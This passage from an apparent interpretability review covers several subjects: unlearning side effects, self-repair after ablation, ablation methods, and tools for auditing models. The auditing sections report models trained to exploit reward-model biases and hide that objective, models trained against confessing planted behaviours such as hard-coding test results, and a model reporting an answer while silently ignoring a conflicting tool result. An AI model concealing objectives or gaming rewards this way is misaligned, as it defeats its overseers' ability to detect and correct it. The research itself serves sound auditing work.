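A comparison of thirteen methods suggests that much of the damage is avoidable. On average across the five main concepts, STEREO stopped 99.8% of direct requests from producing the concept but scored only 18.0 for preserving neighbouring concepts. RECE and SLD also stopped over 99% of direct requests, and scored 56.1 and 58.8 for preservation. Both did at least as well as STEREO on prompts that only hinted at the concept, such as a jockey at a racetrack. So the damage varied widely between methods even though the overlap between concepts was the same. STEREO may, however, protect better against deliberate attacks, which these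 scores don't measure. No method stopped more than 90% of direct requests and also scored above 80 for preserving neighbours.

### Memorised text and arithmetic

Wybitul's and Wang's teams each chose a subject to remove and expected the removal to damage related subjects. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to stop a language model from reciting its training text word for word, and also damaged its arithmetic.

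Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move in a given direction. For a single memorised passage, some directions are very sharply curved, because a small change to the weights along them disrupts the model's recitation. These directions differ from one passage to the next, so they look almost flat when curvature is averaged over many texts, while directions that many inputs use stay curved. Researchers split the weights in three layers of OLMo-2 7B into components, ordered them by average curvature, and deleted the flattest.

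Exact recitation of memorised passages from the training data fell from 99.9% to 3.4%, and perplexity on general text rose from 19.0 to 22.8. The edited model's other abilities suffered very unequally:

| Task | Share of original performance kept (%) |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99 |
| Recalling facts without a text | 74–86 |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74 |
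| Reciting memorised text | 3–16 |

In one example, three cities have 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The edited model wrote out exactly the same reasoning as the original, including the sum 20 + 80 + 160, but answered 220 instead of 260. It did as well as before on computer science questions, but its score on mathematics questions from the same test fell from 23.4% to 15.8%.

Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% relative to the original for naming a company's chief executive, but barely changed for naming a country's largest city. This fits the method's approach of deleting components that look flat on average across inputs. A component that only a few inputs use looks flat whether it holds a memorised poem or an executive's name, so the method can't separate the unwanted ones from the wanted ones.

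Merullo and colleagues suggest two explanations for the loss of arithmetic. The model may have memorised sums much as it memorised passages, or it may calculate them but rely on narrow directions for precision. Their experiment doesn't show which is right.

### Accidental overlap and real dependence

Removing one function can damage another for two reasons. In accidental overlap, the functions share neurons, directions or weights, but neither depends on the other, so a better method might separate them. In real dependence, the wanted ability was built on the unwanted material, so removing that material's influence will change the ability.

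Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that "machine unlearning" should mean producing a model that is approximately indistinguishable from one trained without the forget set. A developer might, for example, train a model on another company's mathematical reasoning traces without permission, then have to remove their influence. If the traces made the model better at mathematics in general, that improvement depends on them, and a model retrained without them would lack it. Unlearning in this sense would therefore have to remove the improvement too, even though the developer would like to keep it. Yoon and colleagues call such an improvement a derived capability.

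The same standard can also require a model to keep some facts from the forget set. If a fact also appears in other documents, the retrained model would still learn it from them, so removing it completely would remove too much.

This is an argument about definitions, and the paper reports no experiment of its own. But it offers a way to divide up collateral damage:

total loss = (original score − retrained score) + (retrained score − edited score)

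Suppose a model scores 80% on chemistry questions and 60% after unlearning biology. If a model retrained without biology articles scores 75%, then 5 of the 20 lost points come from losing those articles, and the other 15 are damage from the unlearning method.

Those 15 points are avoidable in principle, but a more precise deletion might not avoid them. The original model may rely on its knowledge of biology for some of its chemistry, even though a retrained model would have learned that chemistry another way. If so, removing the biology from the finished model also breaks the chemistry, and only further training could rebuild it. Massive activations are similar, in that a finished Llama model needs them but a differently designed model can do without them.

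None of the three experiments includes the full comparison. Wybitul and colleagues had a model trained without biology articles, and used its loss on biology text to decide when to stop unlearning. They don't report how well that model handled medicine or chemistry, which would have shown how much of the damage to those subjects came from real dependence. The equivalent test of Merullo and colleagues' result would be to train a model without the memorised passages and see whether it could still add. That would probably be easy with a small model, and much harder with one whose training data contains sums in millions of documents.

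### Separate modules or shared weights?

These results reflect a broader disagreement about what training produces. One view is that networks contain modules, groups of weights or directions that each carry out a job and can be removed independently. If so, failed removals mostly mean that researchers haven't yet found the right boundaries. The ablations by Lepori's and Saha's teams, described earlier, partly support this view, because both teams removed some functions while largely sparing others.

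The opposing view is that weights are shared by default. Chindemi and Grewe (2026), in *The Ups and Downs of Backprop Weights*, compare an ordinary network to an electric motor in which every part contributes to every function. Any repair to such a motor would mean retuning the whole machine, whereas a mechanic can replace a worn bearing in a normal motor without touching the speed controller. They argue that standard training leads to this sharing because it can adjust every weight that took part in a computation without first identifying which function needs correcting. Sharing also helps a network apply what it learned in one task to another.

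The argument is mostly conceptual, but it includes a clear test. If a function has its own weights, ablating them should impair that function and leave unrelated ones largely intact.

By that test, neither view is right about every pair of functions. If every function had its own module, a good method should be able to remove the concept of dogs, or recitation that involves no arithmetic, with almost no damage to other functions. So far none has. Ordinary training also produced the most entangled of the six Wikipedia models, as we would expect if functions share components by default. But if every function depended on every other, unrelated abilities should suffer about as much as related ones, and they don't. When a concept was erased from a third image model, FLUX, related concepts scored 36 to 41 out of 100 and unrelated ones scored 95 to 99. OLMo-2 lost about a third of its mathematical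 ability and almost none of its logical reasoning.

Most of this evidence is about shared activations, while Chindemi and Grewe's claim is about shared weights. Two features can have overlapping directions even if different weights produce them. Merullo and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about weights, because they deleted components of the weight matrices. Reciting text and doing arithmetic both relied on the flat components, while logical reasoning mostly did not.

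Ordinary training therefore seems to produce heavy sharing between some functions and light sharing between others. Anyone planning to remove a function needs to know how much it shares with the particular abilities they want to keep. Wang and colleagues suggest estimating this before removing anything, since their overlap score requires only the original model's activations.

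## Why does deletion sometimes seem to change nothing?

Researchers have deleted parts of a network that clearly helped to produce an answer and found that the answer barely changed. In some cases, other components had partly compensated for the loss without any retraining, an effect called self-repair. In others, the method of deletion gave a misleading measurement.

### Direct and total effects

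In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair by comparing two measures of a layer's importance. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played.

The final residual vector is a sum, so each layer adds a separate amount to the logit of the model's chosen token, as long as the normalisation divisor stays fixed. This amount is the layer's direct effect. The total effect is how much the logit changes when researchers replace the layer's output and let every later layer respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should usually be at least as large because later layers may also use information from that layer.

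The amount of self-repair is the difference between how much a head adds to the right token's logit and how much deleting the head lowers that logit. If the head adds 0.5 and deleting it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up 0.3.

McGrath and colleagues found that the model compensated for ablated attention layers in two ways. First, other attention layers contributed more, as layer 20 did, for example, when layer 18 was ablated. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Second, late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the logit of the model's top choice, lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted that choice was ablated. Together, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where they were strongest.

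Deleting a component can have little effect even when no other component takes over its function. Suppose one component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Deleting the first also removes the second's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-studied takeover involves sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. After "Mary and John went to a shop. John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this prediction in GPT-2 small to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from it, and three "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output.

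The researchers then knocked out all three name movers. The margin between the logits for the two names fell by only 5%, because other heads were now copying the right name. They called the eight most influential of these heads backup name movers. Only four of the eight had behaved much like the name movers before the knockout. Two others had copied both names equally, and two had copied "John".

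*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the handover more closely. In its experiment, removing the name movers lowered the margin from 2.57 to 2.29, about 11%, while the backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the backup heads were held at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, so their extra contribution was supporting the answer. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, so testing these heads only one at a time would underestimate the importance of all of them.

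### Why later components compensate

Wang and colleagues guessed that this compensation came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors networks that can work without them. But McGrath and colleagues saw the same compensation in a model trained without dropout. They conjecture that ordinary training occasionally breaks components, which would have a similar effect, but they did not test this.

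Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the causes of self-repair by ablating single attention heads on ordinary text in several families of models. The models partly compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers, but the amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

Some of this repair comes from the arithmetic of normalisation. Deleting a head often shortens the residual vector, because the head was writing in roughly the same direction as other components. The final normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges every remaining contribution. If *S* is the divisor before the ablation and *S′* the divisor after it, and no other component changes its output, then

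change in logit = (*S*/*S′* − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S′*) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and *S*/*S′* is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. A 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling cancels around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure only as a rough indication.

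Another part comes from a few neurons that normally counteract the head. In Llama-7B's final feed-forward block, which has 11,008 neurons, the most responsive neuron offset at least 10% of one head's contribution in more than 40% of the cases tested. In a smaller model, the neurons that did this varied between prompts.

Rushing and Nanda also suggest, more speculatively, that several heads can do the same job, and that the first to do it outputs a signal that keeps later heads from repeating it. If that head is missing, so is the signal, and a later head does the job instead. The backup name movers fit this idea, since they also copy names in other kinds of text with nothing ablated. Later heads don't seem to compensate for missing induction heads in this way, so the idea can't apply to every head.

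### Opposition that was already there

A single deletion doesn't show whether a later component switched on in response or was already opposing the deleted part's effect. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) distinguished the two cases by weakening a signal in steps. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, to judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the verdict.

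The researchers controlled the strength of those neurons' signal with a number *λ*. At 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it takes the value it would have for the opposite statement. They then measured how much each later component supported the right verdict. A component that switches on after damage should stay flat at first and then rise. One that responds in proportion should follow a straight line,

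contribution = *b* + *γλ*

where *b* is the part that doesn't depend on the signal. A negative *γ* means that the component contributes more as the signal weakens.

Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at *λ* = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Rescaling by normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response, much less than in Rushing and Nanda's work, although the tasks and components were different. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that could be tested on the name task also followed such a line, always with a negative slope. So even backup heads may respond in proportion to a loss, without any special mechanism for emergencies.

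Opposition of this kind seems to be common in undamaged models too. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer's output tended to partly oppose the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two outputs are equally long vectors, the second cancels a fifth of the first. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models lacked the pattern, and OLMo 7B acquired it somewhere between 5% and 21% of the way through training. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed with it. Deleting a layer should therefore also remove some of the correction it would have prompted.

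Released opposition doesn't explain everything. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten of Pythia-410M's heads one at a time. All ten retrieve information from earlier text. The heads that suppress copying gradually stopped doing so, but separate backup heads also contributed more. Cutting only the direct connection from the ten heads to the backup heads did not make the backup heads contribute more, so their response must depend on something besides the loss of that input.

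These studies date from 2026, but most of the models in them were released in 2024 or earlier, so the studies are weak evidence of how much the largest current models repair themselves.

### Removing whole layers

Language models can also keep working after much larger deletions. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted each layer in turn from GPT-2 and Pythia models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and separately swapped neighbouring layers. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of the original models' prediction accuracy without further training, and models with more layers were more robust. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one.

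The first layer was the main exception, and deleting it was catastrophic. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) also reports that deleting any single layer except the first barely increases perplexity. Lad and colleagues suggest that the first layer works as an extension of the embedding, so without it the later layers receive vectors unlike any in training.

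Middle layers are easier to skip because of the residual stream. Deleting a layer removes its own contribution, but everything that earlier layers added still passes through. Lad and colleagues suspect that training therefore produces many short, overlapping paths whose results combine somewhat like votes. They also think dropout helps explain why GPT-2 is more robust than Pythia. That would make dropout one cause of redundancy, even if self-repair can occur without it.

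Redundancy explains why deleting one layer often does little harm to predictions on ordinary text, but the deleted layer was still contributing. Even when 95% of the original predictions survive, roughly one in twenty has changed, and an average over general text can hide the loss of a rare ability. Removing several parts together may also do serious harm even if the model can do without any one of them. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues could remove any single feed-forward block after the first and the model still completed the names well, but removing all of them made the task impossible. Redundancy also doesn't protect every small part, since deleting a super weight makes the model collapse.

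### Four ways to switch off a component

The size of the damage also depends on what replaces the deleted output. Suppose a component outputs 5.5 when the model reads a true statement and 4.5 when it reads a false one, and half the statements are true. A later component adds this number to a total. The table gives the average squared error in that total for four kinds of ablation.

| Ablation | Replacement | Value in the example | Average squared error |
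|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 for every input | 0 | 25.25 |
| Mean | The component's average output over a chosen set of inputs | 5 | 0.25 |
| Resampling | Its output on another input, picked at random | 5.5 or 4.5 | 0.50 |
| Optimal | The constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to the original ones | 5 | 0.25 |

All four remove the same information, because the replacement no longer depends on whether the statement is true. Yet zero ablation produces 101 times as much error as mean ablation. Nearly all of the excess is shock from removing a constant 5 that was part of the total on every input during training. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation because later components may rely on an average output as if it were a fixed setting.

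The shock can also mislead later components. A false statement lowers this component's output to 0.5 below the midpoint, but zero ablation lowers it to 5 below. A later component that treats low values as "false" therefore receives a signal ten times as strong as a real false statement would produce. In Ahmad and colleagues' terms, every ablation gives the network a dose of altered signal, and with the standard methods the dose depends on the data rather than on the experimenter's choice.

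Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information "deletion" and the insertion of misleading information "spoofing". Their optimal ablation is meant to minimise spoofing. It replaces a component's output with a constant. Gradient descent adjusts this constant, starting from the mean, to minimise the ablated model's loss, measured against the original model's predictions. No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower average loss than the best constant, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, and the average loss of a mixture can't be lower than the loss of its best member.

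In the example, the mean is also the optimal value because the error is squared. In a real network, the mean may not be optimal. If a component outputs 5 on half of its inputs and −5 on the other half, its mean output is 0, a value that later components may never have received.

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small's attention heads and feed-forward blocks, using the name task. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resampling. On this measure, zero ablation made a typical component look about nine times as important as it was.

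These figures come from one task in one small model, and the lowest estimate isn't always the most accurate. A constant fitted to the name task can still supply information that all of the task's prompts share, and so can the average used in mean ablation. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names. Averaging over the task's own prompts would have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice, which the circuit relies on.

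A crude deletion method, such as setting a component's output to zero, can also make the component look less important than it is. Rushing and Nanda found an attention head in Pythia-160M that normally raised the correct token's logit, but zeroing the head's output sometimes raised that logit further. No attention or feed-forward layer came after the head, so the increase could only have come from the normalisation.

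### Two errors, and how to test for them

Anyone who wants to remove a function can therefore underestimate or overestimate how much a part matters. The part may seem unnecessary because another part compensates for its loss, or essential because a crude deletion disrupted the rest of the system. Both errors can occur in the same test and partly cancel out.

The first error could lead someone to delete the main source of an unwanted behaviour while a backup keeps producing it, or to wrongly conclude that a component wasn't responsible. The second could lead them to keep an unwanted function because deleting it seems to badly damage the model, when replacing its output with a suitable constant would have done little harm.

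To guard against the first error, a test should compare direct and total effects. If the total effect is much smaller, the tester can hold later components at their original outputs, or find substitutes and remove those as well. Gong and colleagues' method finds substitutes by ablating every other head twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and ranking the heads by how much their effect grows. On the name task, where the main heads are the name movers, a known backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, or 98% with the normalisation divisors held fixed. The best method that examined only the intact model scored 67%. When the team instead removed three other heads chosen to do similar damage, the 94% figure fell to 40%, so the method was detecting backups for the name movers in particular.

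The method was less precise outside this well-mapped circuit. Across four kinds of mechanism, its scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with each head's contribution to the repair.

To guard against the second error, researchers need to try more than one kind of replacement and control for the size of the disturbance. If a meaningless change of equal size hurts a model as much as a deletion does, researchers can learn little about the deleted part from the damage. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) describes such controls in an image model. They disturb the network at the same place and by the same amount as deleting a block would, but in a way unrelated to what the block computed. One version keeps the size of the change in every channel and scrambles only the signs. Compensation depended on the block's content, not on the size of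 the disturbance.

The test inputs should include cases in which the function is active, since a test averaged over ordinary text may include few of them. They should also cover the tasks that the model must still do. Even a deletion that passes all of these checks may not last, because further training can bring the function back.

No test can cover every combination of parts. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, but they form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Wang and colleagues checked their circuit by removing the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and comparing the results. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads gave similar results in both, which suggested that the circuit was complete. They then searched for sets that would give different results, and found some for which the circuit's margin differed from the model's by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the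 original margin.

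## How are unintended functions found?

In the ablations described so far, researchers already had a function in mind and tested which parts carried it out. The developer of a new model often knows less, and may have only a few odd transcripts or a general worry about what training has produced. An audit is an organised search for hidden or unintended behaviour in such a model.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes two ways to search inside a network. Researchers can split it into components and work out what each one does, or they can start with a concept such as deception and look for components that represent it. Only the first way can turn up a function that nobody thought to look for, but it can leave researchers with millions of components to describe. The main methods, including two that don't look inside the network at all, have different requirements and blind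 spots:

| Method | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural search | Permission to send the model prompts | Behaviour with a rare trigger, or that the model hides |
| Search of training data | The data, and an idea of what to look for | Functions that no document describes |
| Linear probe | Labelled examples of the function | Anything the researcher hasn't thought of |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations from a large body of text | Features missing from the dictionary |
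| Circuit tracing | A prompt that triggers the behaviour | Backup components, and routes used on other prompts |
| Comparison of versions | An earlier or otherwise similar model | Functions that both versions have |
| Weight decomposition | The weights, and a long training run | Parts of the computation that the pieces don't reproduce |

### Searching behaviour and training data

The simplest method is to give a model many prompts and read its answers. Anthropic has automated this with Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model turns short instructions into long conversations with the model under test. Anthropic used automated auditors of this kind for the system cards of Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are reports on the models' abilities and risks published alongside them. Outsiders can also use this method because it doesn't require the model's weights. But it will miss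 misbehavior that occurs only when a prompt mentions one particular company, unless someone thinks to mention that company.

Searching the training data can reveal where a behaviour came from, and works best once someone has noticed the behaviour. OpenAI knew that its models mentioned goblins too often before it audited the reward data and found the cause. A model can also learn harmful behaviour from data that doesn't appear to contain it. A search for advice about harming people would have found nothing in the insecure code that made GPT-4o malicious.

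### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe checks an activation vector *h* for one property by computing

probability that the property is present = *σ*(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *σ* squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training on labelled examples sets the direction *w* and the constant *b*. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* warns that probes detect correlations rather than causes. If all the deceptive examples in a training set happen to mention money, the result may be a money detector. As in the chess and Sokoban experiments, researchers also have to change the activations to find out whether the network uses what the probe reads.

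A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It computes a strength for every feature in its dictionary, then rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ *h* + *b*ₑ)

*ĥ* = *W*_d *f* + *b*_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of *W*_d is the direction of one feature, usually with its length fixed at 1, and the dictionary has many more features than *h* has dimensions. Training minimises

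loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ* (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + …)

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which raises the loss for every active feature, so the autoencoder learns to describe each activation with only a few features. If the network stores many features and uses few at a time, as the superposition hypothesis proposes, the autoencoder's dictionary has a good chance of matching them. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the strongest features instead.

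The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of features. Suppose an activation contains a single feature of strength *a*, and the dictionary has exactly the right direction for it. The loss is then (*a* − *f*)² + *λf*, which is lowest at *f* = *a* − *λ*/2. With *λ* = 0.4, a feature of strength 3 comes out as 2.8, and one of strength 0.1 comes out as zero. The autoencoder can therefore miss a function that only weakly affects the activations.

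Critics object that these dictionaries leave out a lot. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) cites an autoencoder with 16 million features for a single layer of GPT-4. When its reconstruction replaced that layer's activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a version trained with 10% of the compute. A suspicious feature can be real even if the dictionary lacks many others, so the omissions are a serious problem mainly when a search finds nothing suspicious, because an unintended function may be in the part left out.

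### The 2025 auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether people could find an objective planted in a model without being told what it was. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit supposed flaws in its reward model and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, wrote whole numbers with decimal places, and recommended films at the end of unrelated answers.

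They planted the objective in stages, first training the model on synthetic documents describing 52 such biases, which the researchers had made up. They then fine-tuned it on answers that exploited the biases, and used reinforcement learning to reward it for exploiting them and for hiding its objective. They left a few biases out of the later training to test whether the model had learned a general aim or just a list of habits. One of the made-up biases was that reward models give extremely low scores to answers admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour, so concealment was another way to earn reward.

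In one game, four teams tried to find a trained model's hidden objective. Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and did not find it. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and unusual prompts. The result suggests that access to the weights and data helps, but four teams are a small sample, and the game doesn't show how much each kind of access helped because the same teams had both.

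Some of the unusual prompts worked because the model had learned to hide its objective only when answering as an assistant. Information about the biases appeared in 1.2% of samples when auditors had the model write the user's next message, and in 11.4% when they had it continue a passage that described an assistant's odd behaviour and was about to explain the cause.

These figures depend heavily on how the researchers trained the model to hide its objective. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B, and both kinds of prompt exposed it at first. The team then trained the model on pairs of revealing and concealing answers. Although this training used only ordinary conversations, both kinds of prompt almost never exposed the objective afterwards.

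The game is hard for automated investigators. According to *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, an agent built at Anthropic in 2025 solved it in 13% of runs. The success rate rose to 42% when the researchers combined the findings of many runs.

### One feature, from activation to label

Because prompting had failed on their copy of the model, Sheshadri and colleagues examined its internal activity with an existing autoencoder. The autoencoder was made for the original Llama and had not been exposed to the planted objective or the synthetic documents. They summed each feature's activity at the token that marks the assistant's turn, across all the prompts in one of their training sets, and examined the 20 features with the highest totals.

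Feature 30277 stood out because, in conversations, it became active just where the model was exploiting a bias, for example when it gave a country's population in brackets, added an unnecessary decimal place or urged the user to vote. These habits have little in common except the planted objective. The feature was also active on descriptions of the biases in the synthetic documents.

The label "exploiting the reward model" seems to fit the feature in the fine-tuned model, but not in the original Llama. On ordinary conversations, the feature in the original model responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms, and also to discussions of machine learning. An auditor who relied on a label written for the original model would have read "technical content" and probably not investigated the feature further. Fine-tuning can change what a feature responds to, so auditors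 need to check labels on the model they are auditing.

Sheshadri and colleagues found this correlation but did not test whether the feature causes the behaviour. One could test this by subtracting the feature's direction while the model answers prompts to which the biases apply, then counting the needless decimals and film recommendations. The same test with an unrelated feature of similar strength is needed as a control. If subtracting feature 30277 reduced the exploitation, including for biases left out of training, and subtracting the unrelated feature did not, the label would have much better support. OpenAI's team ran a similar test on the "toxic persona" feature, adding and subtracting it. Sheshadri and colleagues also say they don't know whether finding feature 30277 would have led an auditing team to the objective.

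### Explaining odd behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language, a behavior nobody had deliberately introduced. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic traced the cause before the model's release.

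One tool is an autoencoder that describes an activation in text rather than as a list of feature strengths. One copy of the language model turns an activation into a written explanation, and another turns the explanation back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. After training, the rebuilt activations account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

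In each of five transcripts, the model switched to a different language. The explanations mentioned that language well before the switch and hardly mentioned any other foreign language. The explanations also suggested that the model was treating slight cues as evidence that the user was not a native English speaker. The team guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, then searched the data and found such examples.

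The researchers also used circuit tracing to investigate another fault, this time in Opus 4.6. They gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculating tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The written explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. To check this, the team used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each active feature contributed to a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the question, and it outweighed the feature for 92 that came from the tool's result. The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the team interpreted this as the model registering the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive. An attribution graph covers one output at a time, so this one doesn't show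 how often the same thing happens on other problems.

The written explanations contain many false statements about the text the model was reading, and training doesn't make these less common. Explanations often get the theme right but the details wrong, for example by naming a historical source that the text never mentions. Claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Because of these errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the explanations to suggest hypotheses, which they then check in other ways.

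One such check is to edit an explanation and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. In one experiment, a system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model gave even numbers to users who had asked for odd ones. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation at one token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and random changes had less effect. In another test, changing a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time.

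### Comparing two versions of a model

If a function appeared during a known stage of training, auditors can run the same text through the versions of the model from before and after that stage. Subtracting one version's activations from the other's removes much of what the two share. Auditors can then interpret the difference by steering with it, converting it into likely words, or giving it to an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

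Szablewski and colleagues planted harmless quirks in small models by several methods and tested tools for finding them. The best results generally depended on comparing the model with an earlier version, and the tools often performed poorly without one. The researchers point out that many of the most capable models have no natural reference version. A developer can save copies throughout training, but every copy capable enough to be a useful comparison may already contain the unwanted function. Auditors outside the company may have only the finished model.

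### Splitting up the weights

Autoencoders describe the vectors that a network computes, not the weights that compute them. Bushnaq and colleagues instead split each weight matrix *W* into a sum of simple pieces:

*W* = *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + *u*₃*v*₃ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece responds to one pattern, *v*, in the incoming vector and adds one pattern, *u*, to the output. The remainder, Δ, is what the pieces don't cover, and training keeps it small.

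A second network estimates how much each piece matters at each token, as a number *g* between 0 and 1. Training pushes these numbers down so that the method explains each output with as few pieces as possible. The method then tests the estimates by multiplying each piece by a number between *g* and 1, so a piece with *g* = 1 stays at full strength and a piece with *g* = 0 can be set anywhere from zero to full strength. If the estimates are right, the model's predictions should hardly change, whichever multipliers are used.

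The tests have to remove different combinations of pieces because pieces can cancel each other out. Suppose one piece adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removed them together would wrongly count both as unimportant. The method therefore tries random combinations and searches for the most damaging ones.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Nearly 10,000 pieces remained in use, and on average 205 of them, about 2%, mattered at any one token. In the attention layers, many pieces spanned several heads, so studying the heads one by one would have split up these functions.

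This decomposition is incomplete too. When the researchers kept only the pieces rated important, the loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off. The original model had reached that loss after about 8% to 12% of its training. The results held up only moderately when the search for damaging combinations ran for 20 steps, and failed badly at 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect resistance to such attacks isn't desirable, but this is still a wide gap. Their model is also about a thousandth the size of the Llama model in the replicated auditing game.

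### AuditBench

The auditing game involved one model and one objective. *AuditBench* contains 56 models, so researchers can compare tools on many cases. It plants 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B by training on either conversations that demonstrate the behaviour or documents that describe it. It combines each method with each of two kinds of training against confessing the behaviour, and the stronger kind also penalises answers that reveal it.

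An automated investigator, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right. It ran 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Completion of raw text, with automatic prompts | 58.0 |
| Writing the user's next message, with automatic prompts | 53.2 |
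| Forcing the first words of an answer, with automatic prompts | 51.6 |
| The same three tools, without automatic prompts | 34.5–35.0 |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9 |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3 |

The three best tools work without access to the model's internals. Each uses a helper model to write many varied prompts and returns all the answers. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, the same tools didn't help.

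Tools that examine or alter activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, these tools lowered it by three to four percentage points. On the hardest models, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

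Some tools produced good evidence that the investigator then failed to use. In the model that hard-codes test results, the sparse autoencoder identified features related to input and output formats in programming competitions. The investigator still asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour. In two-thirds of the runs where it could have the model complete raw text, it never did. Tools could also distract the investigator. When it had Petri's transcripts, it tested the models about a third as often as it did without them. It recognised excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60.

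The same autoencoder did help with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. In one set of runs, the investigator's successes rose from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16 after features about governance led it to ask about policy. Activation oracles did better, with 14 successes in 16.

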